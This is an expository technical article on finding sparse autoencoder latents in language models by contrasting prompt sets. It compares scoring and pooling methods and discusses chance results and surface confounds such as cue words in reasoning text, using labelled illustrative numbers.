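# Confounds in contrastive activation-difference searches for sparse autoencoder latents

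## Sparse autoencoder latents and the search by activation difference

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that breaks the internal state of another network, usually a language model, into a long list of separate units called latents. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such models, train SAEs because many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a country, a bug in a piece of code, or a particular bridge. An SAE can have millions of latents, far too many to read through, so a researcher who wants the latent for one concept has to search for it. Researchers commonly write some prompts that contain the concept and some that do not, then rank all the latents by how much more active they are on the first set than on the second. This ranking takes little compute, but it can put a wrong latent at the top or rank the right one so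 low that nobody looks at it.

### What an SAE takes apart

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's activation vector at a given point in the stack is the vector that represents the token there.

In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update for layer $\ell$ as

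$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention term is in. Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. The running sum is the residual stream. At any layer it holds everything the model has computed about the current token so far, in the description that *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives. The vector at "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" can therefore carry a good deal more than the word "bridge", since attention has had the chance to bring in "Golden Gate" from the tokens before it.

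A single coordinate of a model's internal state rarely means anything on its own, because individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain. SAEs rest on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, that the model uses many more directions than the vector has coordinates, and that only a few of them are present on any one token. If that is roughly right, a network should be able to learn the directions from a large sample of activation vectors.

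The encoder of an SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The result is the latent's activation on that token, and it is either zero or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

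Each $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, and $F$ is the number of latents in the dictionary, which is the name for the full set. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises latent activations, weighted by $\lambda$, and pushes most latents to exactly zero on any given token. It includes the length of each direction, $\lVert d_i \rVert$, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the SAE's output, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate.

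These equations come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Other SAE designs achieve sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it. A search by activation difference works the same way on all of them.

Researchers need a way to search for relevant latents because even the smaller dictionaries contain a lot to inspect by hand. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the latents may miss up to 35% of it. Public dictionaries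 tend to be smaller. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), an audit of latent labels in Google's Gemma 3 models, used dictionaries of 16,384 latents with 10 to 20 active at a time.

### Latents and concepts

The SAE's training objective does not refer to concepts. The SAE learns whatever directions give a good reconstruction while keeping latent activity low, and people interpret those directions afterwards. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts, and add that a model may use concepts for which people have no words. A latent, by contrast, is a single learned unit with one value per token. It may track a concept closely, track only part of it, or track something that tends to appear nearby.

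Many papers use "feature" for both the latent and the concept, but some distinguish them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "latent" for the direction that the SAE has learned and "feature" for the concept the model actually operates on. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead use "feature" for the numerical value and "concept" for a characteristic that a text has or lacks. The distinction matters more than the terms, because a search ranks latents while the searcher wants to find a concept. The target latent is the one that tracks the concept, if the dictionary contains such a latent.

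To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher looks at the texts on which it is most active. For large dictionaries, a language model does this reading. In the basic version that Peng and colleagues describe, the researcher gives the model some texts with high activation and some with low activation, asks what the high-activation texts have in common, and uses the answer as the latent's label. The researcher can then test the label by having a language model mark new texts for the presence of the concept and checking how well the marks agree with the activations. The label is inferred from a sample of texts, and it may seem convincing even if it scores poorly on this test.

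### From single prompts to prompt sets

Templeton and colleagues began with the simplest possible search. They gave the model one prompt related to the concept, picked a token, and looked at the latents with the highest activation there. On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five in the dictionary of 34 million were these:

1. a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge itself;
2. a latent for the word "bridge" in several languages;
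3. a latent for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate";
4. a latent for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, again across languages;
5. a latent for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

All five latents are sensible responses to the same token. The target depends on what the searcher is looking for, and it can't be identified from one prompt because the prompt has all five properties. The Golden Gate Bridge latent happened to rank first. If the searcher had been looking for a landmark latent, the target would have ranked fifth, below two latents that respond to a word.

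The example is also a favorable one. The paper reports that the top latents on a prompt often had to do with syntax, punctuation or specific words. On a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, several latents responded strongly just to the start of the text. Excluding those, the latent with the highest average activation was for a need or desire to be alone, but the next two responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone".

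To address this, Templeton and colleagues used sets of prompts. They kept only latents that were active on every prompt in a set about the concept, and often excluded any that were also active on "negative" prompts without the concept. They sometimes had a Claude model write the prompts to get more variety. They found the filter very useful for isolating a concept quickly, and it mattered most with image prompts. In one case they also fitted a linear classifier to latent activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable code.

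This kind of filter either keeps or removes a latent. It removes any latent that activates even faintly on one negative prompt or fails to activate on one positive prompt. Taking the difference between a latent's mean activations on the two sets of prompts gives a graded score instead. Researchers already used this step in steering, the practice of adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. Contrastive activation addition, a steering method from before SAEs were common in this work, builds its direction from contrasting prompts or examples. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a version for SAEs that takes the difference between mean latent activations and keeps only its largest and smallest components.

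### The difference score

The search in its current form starts with a set of positive prompts, which contain the concept, and a set of negative prompts, which do not. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the activation vectors at one layer, and passes these through the SAE's encoder. This gives one activation per latent for each token in every prompt.

Prompts differ in length, so the next step is pooling, which turns a latent's activations on the tokens of a prompt into one number. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, take the mean over all tokens. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take the maximum, so that long texts and repeated words weigh less. A third option is to use a single position, such as the last token. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*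 compared the last token with the mean in its audit of labels, and only the last token cleanly separated the conditions from their baselines. The right choice presumably depends on where in the prompt the concept becomes apparent.

With $a_i(x)$ for the pooled activation of latent $i$ on prompt $x$, $P$ for the positive prompts and $N$ for the negative ones, the difference score is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_i(x)$$

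The researcher sorts the latents by $\Delta_i$ and inspects those at the top of the list, either by reading the texts that activate each latent or by relying on its label. The inspected latents form the shortlist, and the rank at which inspection stops is the cutoff. Some researchers sort by a variant of the score, such as the difference divided by its spread.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the subtraction affects the five latents from the "Bridge" example. Suppose the searcher wants a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and writes positive prompts that name that bridge and negative prompts that name the Brooklyn Bridge.

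| Latent (illustration, invented numbers) | Mean on positive prompts | Mean on negative prompts | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | 8.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Phrases with "Golden Gate" | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Names of landmarks | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| "Bridge" in names of particular bridges | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| The word "bridge" | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The latent for the word "bridge" ranked second on the single prompt but drops to the bottom, because the negative prompts contain the word just as often. The latent for "Golden Gate" phrases stays near the top, because none of the negative prompts contains that phrase. These negatives would be a poor choice for finding a latent for landmarks in general, because the Brooklyn Bridge is also a landmark and the subtraction would remove most of that latent's score. The formula scores any difference between the two sets, whether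 or not the searcher intended it.

The method remains in regular use. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) lists differences between class means among the standard ways practitioners pick latents, alongside correlations and separate tests on each latent. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) uses the score to choose latents for steering text towards medical, financial and legal topics, with Wikipedia passages as the negative set. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning with prompts that ask for a direct answer, ranks latents by the absolute size of the difference, and then steers the candidates one at a time to see which of them change the model's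 answers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that the company also used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, its published safety report on that model. It lists this among several workarounds that had "varying degrees of success", and calls many latents "boring", meaning that they respond to syntax or to the specific tokens in which the model happens to express a decision.

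### How a search can end

A search by activation difference can find the target latent, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent is among the clearest published examples. The evidence for it includes much more than its rank on one prompt. Templeton and colleagues found that its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, and that it had the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. When they held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

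In the second case, the searcher accepts a latent that scores well and has plausible examples but tracks something other than the concept. Ma and colleagues argue that this has happened repeatedly with latents for "reasoning", many of which respond to a few characteristic words.

In the third case, the dictionary contains the target latent but the searcher misses it. This failure is the hardest to notice because, to the searcher, it looks the same as a dictionary with no such latent. It can also happen after the searcher accepts a wrong latent near the top of the list, since they then have little reason to keep reading down to the right one.

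Three sources of error produce most of these failures. The positive and negative prompts may differ in wording or format as well as in the concept, so latents for the wording or format also score highly. The prompts may share context that activates the target latent on both sides, or keeps it silent on both, so its activation difference is small. Or the target latent may score fairly high but still fall below the cutoff.

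## What the difference score measures

A latent fires on a token when its activation there is above zero. Its average over a set of prompts depends on how often it fires and on how strong its activation is when it does. Let $p_i^+$ be the share of tokens in the positive prompts on which latent $i$ fires, and $m_i^+$ its mean activation on those tokens, with $p_i^-$ and $m_i^-$ for the negative prompts. If all prompts have the same length and the researcher pools by the mean, the difference score is

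$$\Delta_i = p_i^+ m_i^+ - p_i^- m_i^-$$

A product counts as zero where the latent never fires. For other kinds of pooling the formula still holds if $p$ is the share of prompts with a pooled value above zero and $m$ is the mean of those values. The same score can also be written as

$$\Delta_i = (p_i^+ - p_i^-)\,\frac{m_i^+ + m_i^-}{2} \;+\; \frac{p_i^+ + p_i^-}{2}\,(m_i^+ - m_i^-)$$

The difference score adds the gap in firing rate, weighted by average strength, to the gap in strength, weighted by average firing rate. A latent that always fires at strength 10, and whose firing rate is 10 percentage points higher on tokens in the positive prompts, scores 1. A latent that fires on every token of both sets and is one unit stronger on the positives also scores 1. The two latents rank equally, though they behave quite differently.

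Activation strength distorts the difference score because latents have no common scale. The activations of the 100 candidate latents that Ma and colleagues found in one layer of Gemma 3 12B had a mean of 558 on reasoning text but a median of 144, with a tenth above 2,010. Some latents also activate strongly on almost any text. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and listed the 80 with the highest mean activation for each of four parts of speech. The four lists had about 18% of their latents in common. Subtraction removes most of what such a latent contributes, but a small relative change in a large activation can still exceed a large relative change in a small one. A hypothetical latent that averages 200 on the negatives and 210 on the positives would outrank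 one that goes from 0 to 8.

The scale of a latent's activation is partly arbitrary, since a longer direction can make up for a weaker activation. Guo and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by the length of the latent's direction. This lets them compare latents by their contributions to the model's activation vector, though latents with large contributions still have an advantage.

### Mean and maximum pooling

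The difference score can depend heavily on how activations are pooled across tokens. For example, suppose every prompt has 40 tokens. The target latent fires at strength 8 on 2 tokens of each positive prompt and never fires on the negatives. Another latent responds to a formal style, and its strength is 3 whenever it fires. It fires on an average of 30 tokens per positive prompt and 20 per negative prompt, but the counts vary enough that some negative prompts have more firing tokens than some positive ones.

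| Latent (illustration, invented numbers) | Mean pooling: positives | Mean pooling: negatives | Score | Maximum pooling: positives | Maximum pooling: negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Formal style | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With mean pooling, the target's score is 2/40 × 8 = 0.4, and the style latent's is 30/40 × 3 − 20/40 × 3 = 0.75. The style latent ranks higher even though the target separates the two sets perfectly. Averaging dilutes the target's score because it fires on so few tokens, and it would have to fire on at least four tokens per prompt to rank higher. With maximum pooling, the style latent scores 0 because its maximum activation is 3 in every prompt in both sets.

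Mean pooling suits properties that spread over a whole text, and maximum pooling suits those that show up on a few tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods on three tasks with environmental, social and governance text. Last-token pooling worked best on the environmental task, and maximum pooling worked best on the other two. That study pooled whole activation vectors instead of SAE latents, but averaging dilutes a signal confined to a few tokens in both cases. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which also works with concept directions in activation space, finds that a concept's few highest token activations carry its most reliable signal, which also favors maximum pooling.

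The loss from averaging can be severe. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained SAEs on models that control robots. For one model, they averaged activations over the 50 tokens that encode a movement, and the SAE's reconstruction still explained over 95% of the variance. Yet running the model on that reconstruction cut the robot's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it. In another of their models, averaging made no difference. The experiment tested reconstruction, not search, but it shows that explained variance can stay high even when averaging removes information the model needs.

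With maximum pooling, one stray token can set the value for a whole prompt, and longer prompts have more chances of a high peak. A researcher who knows where the concept should become apparent can avoid both problems by reading a single position. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) looked for latents that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a player, film, city or song. It read activations only at the last token of the name, where earlier work had found that models gather information about the entity. This method fails if the researcher picks the wrong position, since a latent that fires one token later scores zero.

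A researcher can also discard activation strength. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) sums each latent over a text and reduces the sum to a yes or no. Classifiers trained on these binary values did better than classifiers trained on the model's hidden states or on word counts. At least for classifying texts, whether a latent fired at all may carry much of the useful information.

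### Alternatives to the raw difference

Maximum pooling recovered the target latent in the example above, but it doesn't correct for differences in activation scale between latents. The next table adds three competing latents. Each value is a latent's highest activation in a prompt, and the prompt sets are the same size.

- The target peaks at 6 on half the positive prompts and at 10 on the other half, and never fires on the negatives.
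- A broad latent peaks at 50 on half the positives and a quarter of the negatives, and at 10 on all other prompts, so that its peaks average 30 and 20.
- A narrow latent covers one variety of the concept. It fires at 20 on a fifth of the positives and never on the negatives.
- A cue latent responds to a word that happens to be in every positive prompt and no negative one. It peaks at 10 or 14, equally often.

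| Latent (illustration, invented numbers) | Raw difference | Cohen's d | Area under ROC curve | Difference in firing frequency | Matthews correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 8 | 5.7 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Broad | 10 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Narrow | 4 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Cue | 12 | 8.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

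By raw difference the broad latent beats the target, 10 to 8, although its peaks overlap heavily between the sets. Cohen's d corrects this by dividing the difference by the spread within the sets:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}}{s_i}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n_+-1)(s_i^+)^2 + (n_--1)(s_i^-)^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}}$$

Here $\bar a_i^+$ and $\bar a_i^-$ are the latent's mean pooled activations, $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ their standard deviations, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ the numbers of prompts. The broad latent's standard deviation is about 19, so its difference of 10 gives a score of only 0.5. Ma and colleagues rank by this score. When the two sets are the same size, ranking by the ordinary correlation between a latent's activation and the prompt's label gives the same order, since $r = d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual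 Treatments*, rescale each latent to a standard deviation of one over all texts and rank by the absolute difference in means, which gives the same order apart from sign.

Dividing by the spread can cause the opposite error. A latent that barely changes, from 0.10 to 0.11, has a Cohen's d of 2 if its standard deviation is 0.005. Cohen's d also has a ceiling for latents that fire on only some of the positive prompts. In large prompt sets, a latent that fires at a fixed strength on a share $q$ of the positives and never on the negatives has $d = \sqrt{2q/(1-q)}$. For the narrow latent, this is 0.7 however strongly it fires.

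Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, standardise over the latents of the dictionary instead of over prompts. They subtract the average difference of all latents and divide by the standard deviation of those differences. Both numbers are the same for every latent, so this cannot change the order within one comparison. It lets them average two comparisons on a common scale, though, and the averaging changes the order a good deal. The latent with the largest raw difference in one comparison, 31.55, came 15th overall, while the latent that came first had a raw difference of 11.87.

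The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive prompt has a higher activation than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. It uses only the order of the activations, so it is unaffected by their scale, by outliers, or by the width of the gap between positive and negative activations. Rare latents also score low. If a latent fires on a share $q$ of the positives and on no negatives, its AUC is $0.5 + q/2$. Ma and colleagues required an AUC of at least 0.6, which would exclude any such latent that fires on less than a fifth of the positive prompts, even though every prompt on which it fires is positive. In the table, the AUC is the only standardised score that ranks the broad latent above the narrow one.

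The difference in firing frequency is the share of positive prompts on which a latent fires minus the share of negative prompts on which it fires. Ferrando and colleagues compute it at their chosen token and call it the separation score. To find a latent that works for players, films, cities and songs, they take each latent's lowest score across the four types and choose the latent for which this is highest. They exclude any latent that fires on more than 2% of random tokens from general text. The score suits latents that switch cleanly on and off, but it counts weak and strong activations equally, so a latent that fires faintly on every negative prompt and strongly on every positive one scores zero.

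Ma and colleagues also tried the ratio of the two frequencies, with 0.01 added to each. The ratio puts rare latents first. For example, a latent that fires on 5% of the positives and none of the negatives would get a ratio of 6, while one that fires on 90% of the positives and 30% of the negatives would get about 3. The simple difference would rank the second latent higher, at 0.60 against 0.05.

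Matthews correlation is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether the latent fires and whether the prompt is positive. For sets of equal size it is

$$\frac{f^+ - f^-}{\sqrt{(f^+ + f^-)(2 - f^+ - f^-)}}$$

where $f^+$ and $f^-$ are the two firing frequencies. The numerator is the difference in firing frequency. The denominator is largest for latents that fire on half of all prompts, so for the same difference this score prefers latents that fire on few prompts or on nearly all. Frequencies of 20% and 0% give 0.33, and 60% and 40% give 0.20. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, a benchmark for concepts with many members, such as animals or countries, use Matthews correlation to pick the SAE latents for each concept. Like the frequency difference, it loses everything about strength above the firing threshold.

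Mutual information measures how much a latent's activation reduces uncertainty about which set a prompt came from. Its maximum is one bit when the two sets are the same size. It is the only score here that responds to any difference between the two distributions. For example, a latent that fires at 10 on every positive prompt, and at 5 or 15 equally often on the negatives, has equal means, an AUC of 0.5 and no difference in frequency, but a mutual information of one bit. Fereidouni and colleagues make this point about scores based on means or on counts of active units, noting that a unit can respond to several concepts at clearly different levels. Their own separability score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals mutual information when the two sets are weighted equally. Mutual information has no sign, so its ranking mixes latents that fire less on the concept with those that fire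 more. It also requires estimating whole distributions, and estimates from few prompts tend to be too high.

Grant and colleagues multiply Cohen's d by the share of samples in which the latent is among the most active. This favors common latents and pushes rare, specific ones further down the ranking.

The choice of score may matter less than these examples suggest. Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 latents by Cohen's d, AUC and frequency ratio for one model and layer, and each pair of lists overlapped substantially. Some of the overlap arose because every latent first had to pass the same thresholds on effect size, significance and AUC. Changing the texts made a much bigger difference. When they kept Cohen's d but replaced one set of reasoning texts with another, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents stayed the same, depending on the model and layer.

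### Cues that always accompany the concept

The cue latent scores at least as well as the target in every column of the table. A better formula would not fix this, because all of the scores use only the activations and the labels. If the word is in every positive prompt and no negative one, the labels for the word and the concept are identical, so every score for "tracks the word" equals the score for "tracks the concept". Separating the two requires different prompts, such as negatives that contain the word.

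Fitting all the latents together doesn't help either. Feldman and colleagues pass their best 16 to 256 latents to a logistic regression with a penalty that drops redundant ones, then rank the latents by how consistently they get large coefficients across fits. If the target latent and the cue latent always fire together, one of them is enough for the regression. Rescaling removes the advantage of a larger activation, but the regression may still keep the cue latent, because its activation varies less within each set relative to the gap between the sets (in the table, its Cohen's d is 8.5, against 5.7 for the target).

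Guo and colleagues prove that scores computed from observed activations and outputs, including differences in class means, cannot in general determine what happens when someone intervenes on a latent. For example, suppose a model's internal state has two coordinates that are always equal, and its output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a perfect fit with a slope of 1, yet changing that coordinate alone has no effect. In another of their examples, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the latent that their discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

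*MoRFI* (2026) tested the difference in means directly, though it compares differently fine-tuned versions of a model rather than prompt sets, and selects latents by its own criterion. With lists of equal length, ranking by difference in means agreed with that criterion on only 18% to 41% of selections. The study then took the latents its criterion had rejected and steered with the forty that ranked highest by difference in means in each direction. Only 11% of these improved accuracy in Llama, 24% in Gemma and 33% in Mistral. The test is somewhat unfair to the difference in means because it leaves out the latents on which the two methods agreed, but a large difference was clearly not enough to make a latent useful for steering.

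### Differences that arise by chance

Some latents unrelated to the prompts' labels will also score high by chance. Every score has a standard error, which is how much it typically varies from one sample of prompts to another. Suppose that a dictionary has 16,384 latents, that none is related to the concept, and that their scores are normally distributed around zero. Each latent then has a 0.135% chance of scoring more than three standard errors above zero, so about 22 irrelevant latents would do so (16,384 × 0.00135), enough to fill a shortlist of twenty.

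The real number of chance hits is probably lower, because many latents never fire on the prompts and score exactly zero. With 100 prompts on each side, a latent that fires on fewer than nine prompts also cannot exceed three standard errors, even if all of those prompts are on the positive side. If only 6,000 latents fired often enough for the normal approximation to hold, the expected number of chance hits would be about eight. Latents also tend to fire together, so a single search may find no chance hits or many at once.

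Chance differences look larger when there are fewer prompts. For an irrelevant latent, the standard error of Cohen's d is about $\sqrt{2/n}$, with $n$ prompts on each side. Three standard errors are then a d of 1.3 with ten prompts per side, 0.4 with a hundred, and 0.13 with a thousand. Ma and colleagues used a thousand texts per side and required a d of at least 0.3. They also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of latents tested. For an error rate of 1% and 16,384 latents, the probability of a chance result must be below about six in ten million. In one comparison with Gemma 2 9B, only 78 latents passed all their thresholds. Chance therefore can't plausibly explain their candidates, yet many still fired when the researchers inserted a few associated words into unrelated text. A confound is a real difference between the prompt sets, so adding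 more prompts of the same kind only makes it more statistically significant.

A permutation null estimates how high the best latent would score by chance, without assuming a normal distribution. The researcher shuffles the positive and negative labels across the prompts, recomputes all the scores, records the highest, and repeats this many times. Because each repetition takes the maximum over the whole dictionary, the method accounts for the number of latents and for those that fire together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this 200 times for a comparison of philosophical and practical answers from Qwen3-1.7B. The highest difference averaged 1.43 with shuffled labels, compared with 31.55 with the real labels, and no shuffle came near the real value.

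They used raw differences here because shuffling the labels shrinks the differences of all latents, and so also shrinks the standard deviation across the dictionary. Dividing the differences by that standard deviation cancels the change that the test should detect. In their data, the largest standardised difference was higher with random labels than with real ones.

A bootstrap instead measures how stable the ranking is. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the existing prompts, with repeats allowed, ranks the latents again, and repeats this several hundred times. In 500 such resamples, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's twelve main latents were in the top 50 every time, but their exact ranks were less certain. The 95% interval was 1 to 2 for the top latent, but 8 to 17 and 3 to 22 for two others that the paper relies on. If the researchers had stopped at rank ten, whether they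 saw these two would have depended partly on which prompts they happened to use.

Both procedures shuffled or resampled individual answers, with a hundred answers per prompt. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so the results probably understate how much a new set of prompts would change the ranking. Shuffling or resampling whole prompts would be a stricter test, but it would still reuse the prompts the researcher already has. Ma and colleagues found little overlap between lists from different reasoning texts, and no bootstrap within one set of texts would reveal that kind of instability.

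In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) limits the share of false finds on the list rather than the chance of even one. For each latent, the method builds an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that relates to the other latents in the same way but has no information of its own about the label. It keeps a latent only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy. In a test on text sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small research model, the method kept 129 of 512 highly active latents with a target of at most 10% false finds on average. The guarantee depends on a good model of how the latents vary. Enkhbayar uses a normal distribution, which is a doubtful fit for values that are often exactly zero. A latent for an accompanying cue would also pass, since its relation to the label is real.

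### Testing on new prompts

A latent's score on the prompts that selected it is too high on average, because the search favors latents that separate those prompts partly by chance. The effect is extreme when the prompt sets are small. Suppose there are five positive and five negative prompts, and a latent is unrelated to the concept but has a different activation on each prompt. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten prompts get the highest activations, so the latent has a 1 in 252 chance of separating the sets perfectly. Among 16,384 such latents, about 65 would have an AUC of 1 on the search prompts, but their average AUC on new prompts would be 0.5.

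The remedy is to select latents on some prompts and measure their separation on others. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) picks the latent with the largest mean difference on training texts, fits a classifier to that latent on the same texts, and reports accuracy on separate test texts. Guo and colleagues chose their latents on 7,063 prompts and estimated effects on another 1,755. Prompts used to choose the pooling, score or layer no longer count as new, so Ferrando and colleagues split their entities into three parts and kept 40% for the final test.

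Comparing material that should show no difference is a useful check on the whole procedure. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), which measures how well separately trained SAEs agree, randomly split a neutral pool of documents in half twenty times. Two splits gave a difference that would count as significant at the 5% level, while one would be expected by chance.

New prompts remove the inflation, but not a confound that they share with the old ones. If the same template produced both sets, a cue latent does just as well on the test prompts as it did in the search. A stricter check uses a different kind of evidence as well as different texts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selected latents that fired unusually often just before a particular token, so it treated passing a test of that association as guaranteed. It then removed each latent's contribution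 on separate texts and measured whether the model got worse at predicting that token in particular. The model did so for 45% of the selected latents, against 0.5% of equally active controls.

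## Surface differences between the prompt sets

Texts that share a concept usually share other properties too. Worked solutions to math problems tend to use the same connecting phrases and layout, and to end with an answer, so they differ from ordinary web pages in vocabulary, format and completeness as well as in reasoning. A search that compares the two sets often favors latents for these surface properties over the target latent, because the properties tend to be more uniform across the positive prompts than the concept is.

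Suppose a researcher is looking for a latent that represents backtracking, where a text abandons one approach and tries another. The researcher uses worked solutions as positive prompts and web pages as negative prompts. Assume that each latent reaches the same peak activation whenever it fires.

| Latent (illustration, invented numbers) | Fires on positives | Fires on negatives | Peak | Difference score | AUC |
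|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "wait" | 90% | 5% | 12 | 10.2 | 0.93 |
| A stated final answer | 95% | 35% | 12 | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| Numbered steps | 80% | 10% | 10 | 7.0 | 0.85 |
| Backtracking (target) | 60% | 2% | 10 | 5.8 | 0.79 |

The target latent almost never fires on the negatives, yet it comes last on both scores. It can't score much higher, because only about 60% of the solutions backtrack, while nearly all contain "wait" and state an answer. A searcher who stopped after three latents would have three plausible candidates and miss the target.

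### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Ma and colleagues tested how often searches for reasoning latents go wrong in this way. By their criteria, a genuine reasoning latent must fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It must also not fire on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and it must keep firing when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the logic.

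The researchers ran the search in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones tested seven layers with each of two collections of reasoning text. Three layers came from Gemma 3 12B, three from Gemma 3 4B, and one from a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One collection, s1K, has 1,000 hard math problems with detailed solutions, and the other has 6,000 questions and answers on many subjects, with the reasoning written out. Six more configurations covered Llama 3.1 8B and two older Gemma 2 models, and the last two changed the ranking score. The negative texts always came from the Pile, a large collection of general text, mostly from the web. The researchers cut every text to 64 tokens and kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d. In the main configurations, these latents had an average d of 0.68 to 1.04, a medium to large effect by the usual conventions.

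Token injection tests the second criterion. For each candidate, the researchers found the tokens and short sequences on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning texts, and inserted a few of them into text from the Pile. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or adding one three-token sequence. They measured how much the candidate's activation rose compared with unmodified text, again as a Cohen's d, and classified the candidate by the largest rise.

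| Class | Rise in activation (Cohen's d) | Share of candidates, main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The shares are out of 1,400 candidates, although some latents appear on more than one list. In each main configuration, 45% to 90% of candidates fell into the first three classes. Including the other eight configurations widens the range to 43% to 96%.

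These totals include some small effects. If activations were normally distributed, a rise of 0.2 would mean that a text with inserted tokens had a higher activation than an unmodified one only about 56% of the time. Just over half of the main candidates had a rise of 0.5 or more when a few tokens were inserted. Effects were much weaker in the Gemma 2 models, where only 1% to 8% of candidates were in the strongest class and the average rise was 0.21 to 0.29, compared with 0.52 to 1.47 in the main configurations.

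Taking the best of eight methods favors larger effects, but chance can't explain much of the result, because with 500 texts on each side, a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors. The comparison with unmodified text is a more serious concern, because three stray words at the start of a passage disrupt it whatever the words are. In the one configuration where the researchers compared methods, inserting tokens at the start worked best for 70% of candidates. Inserting equally odd but unrelated words would show how much of the rise comes from the disruption.

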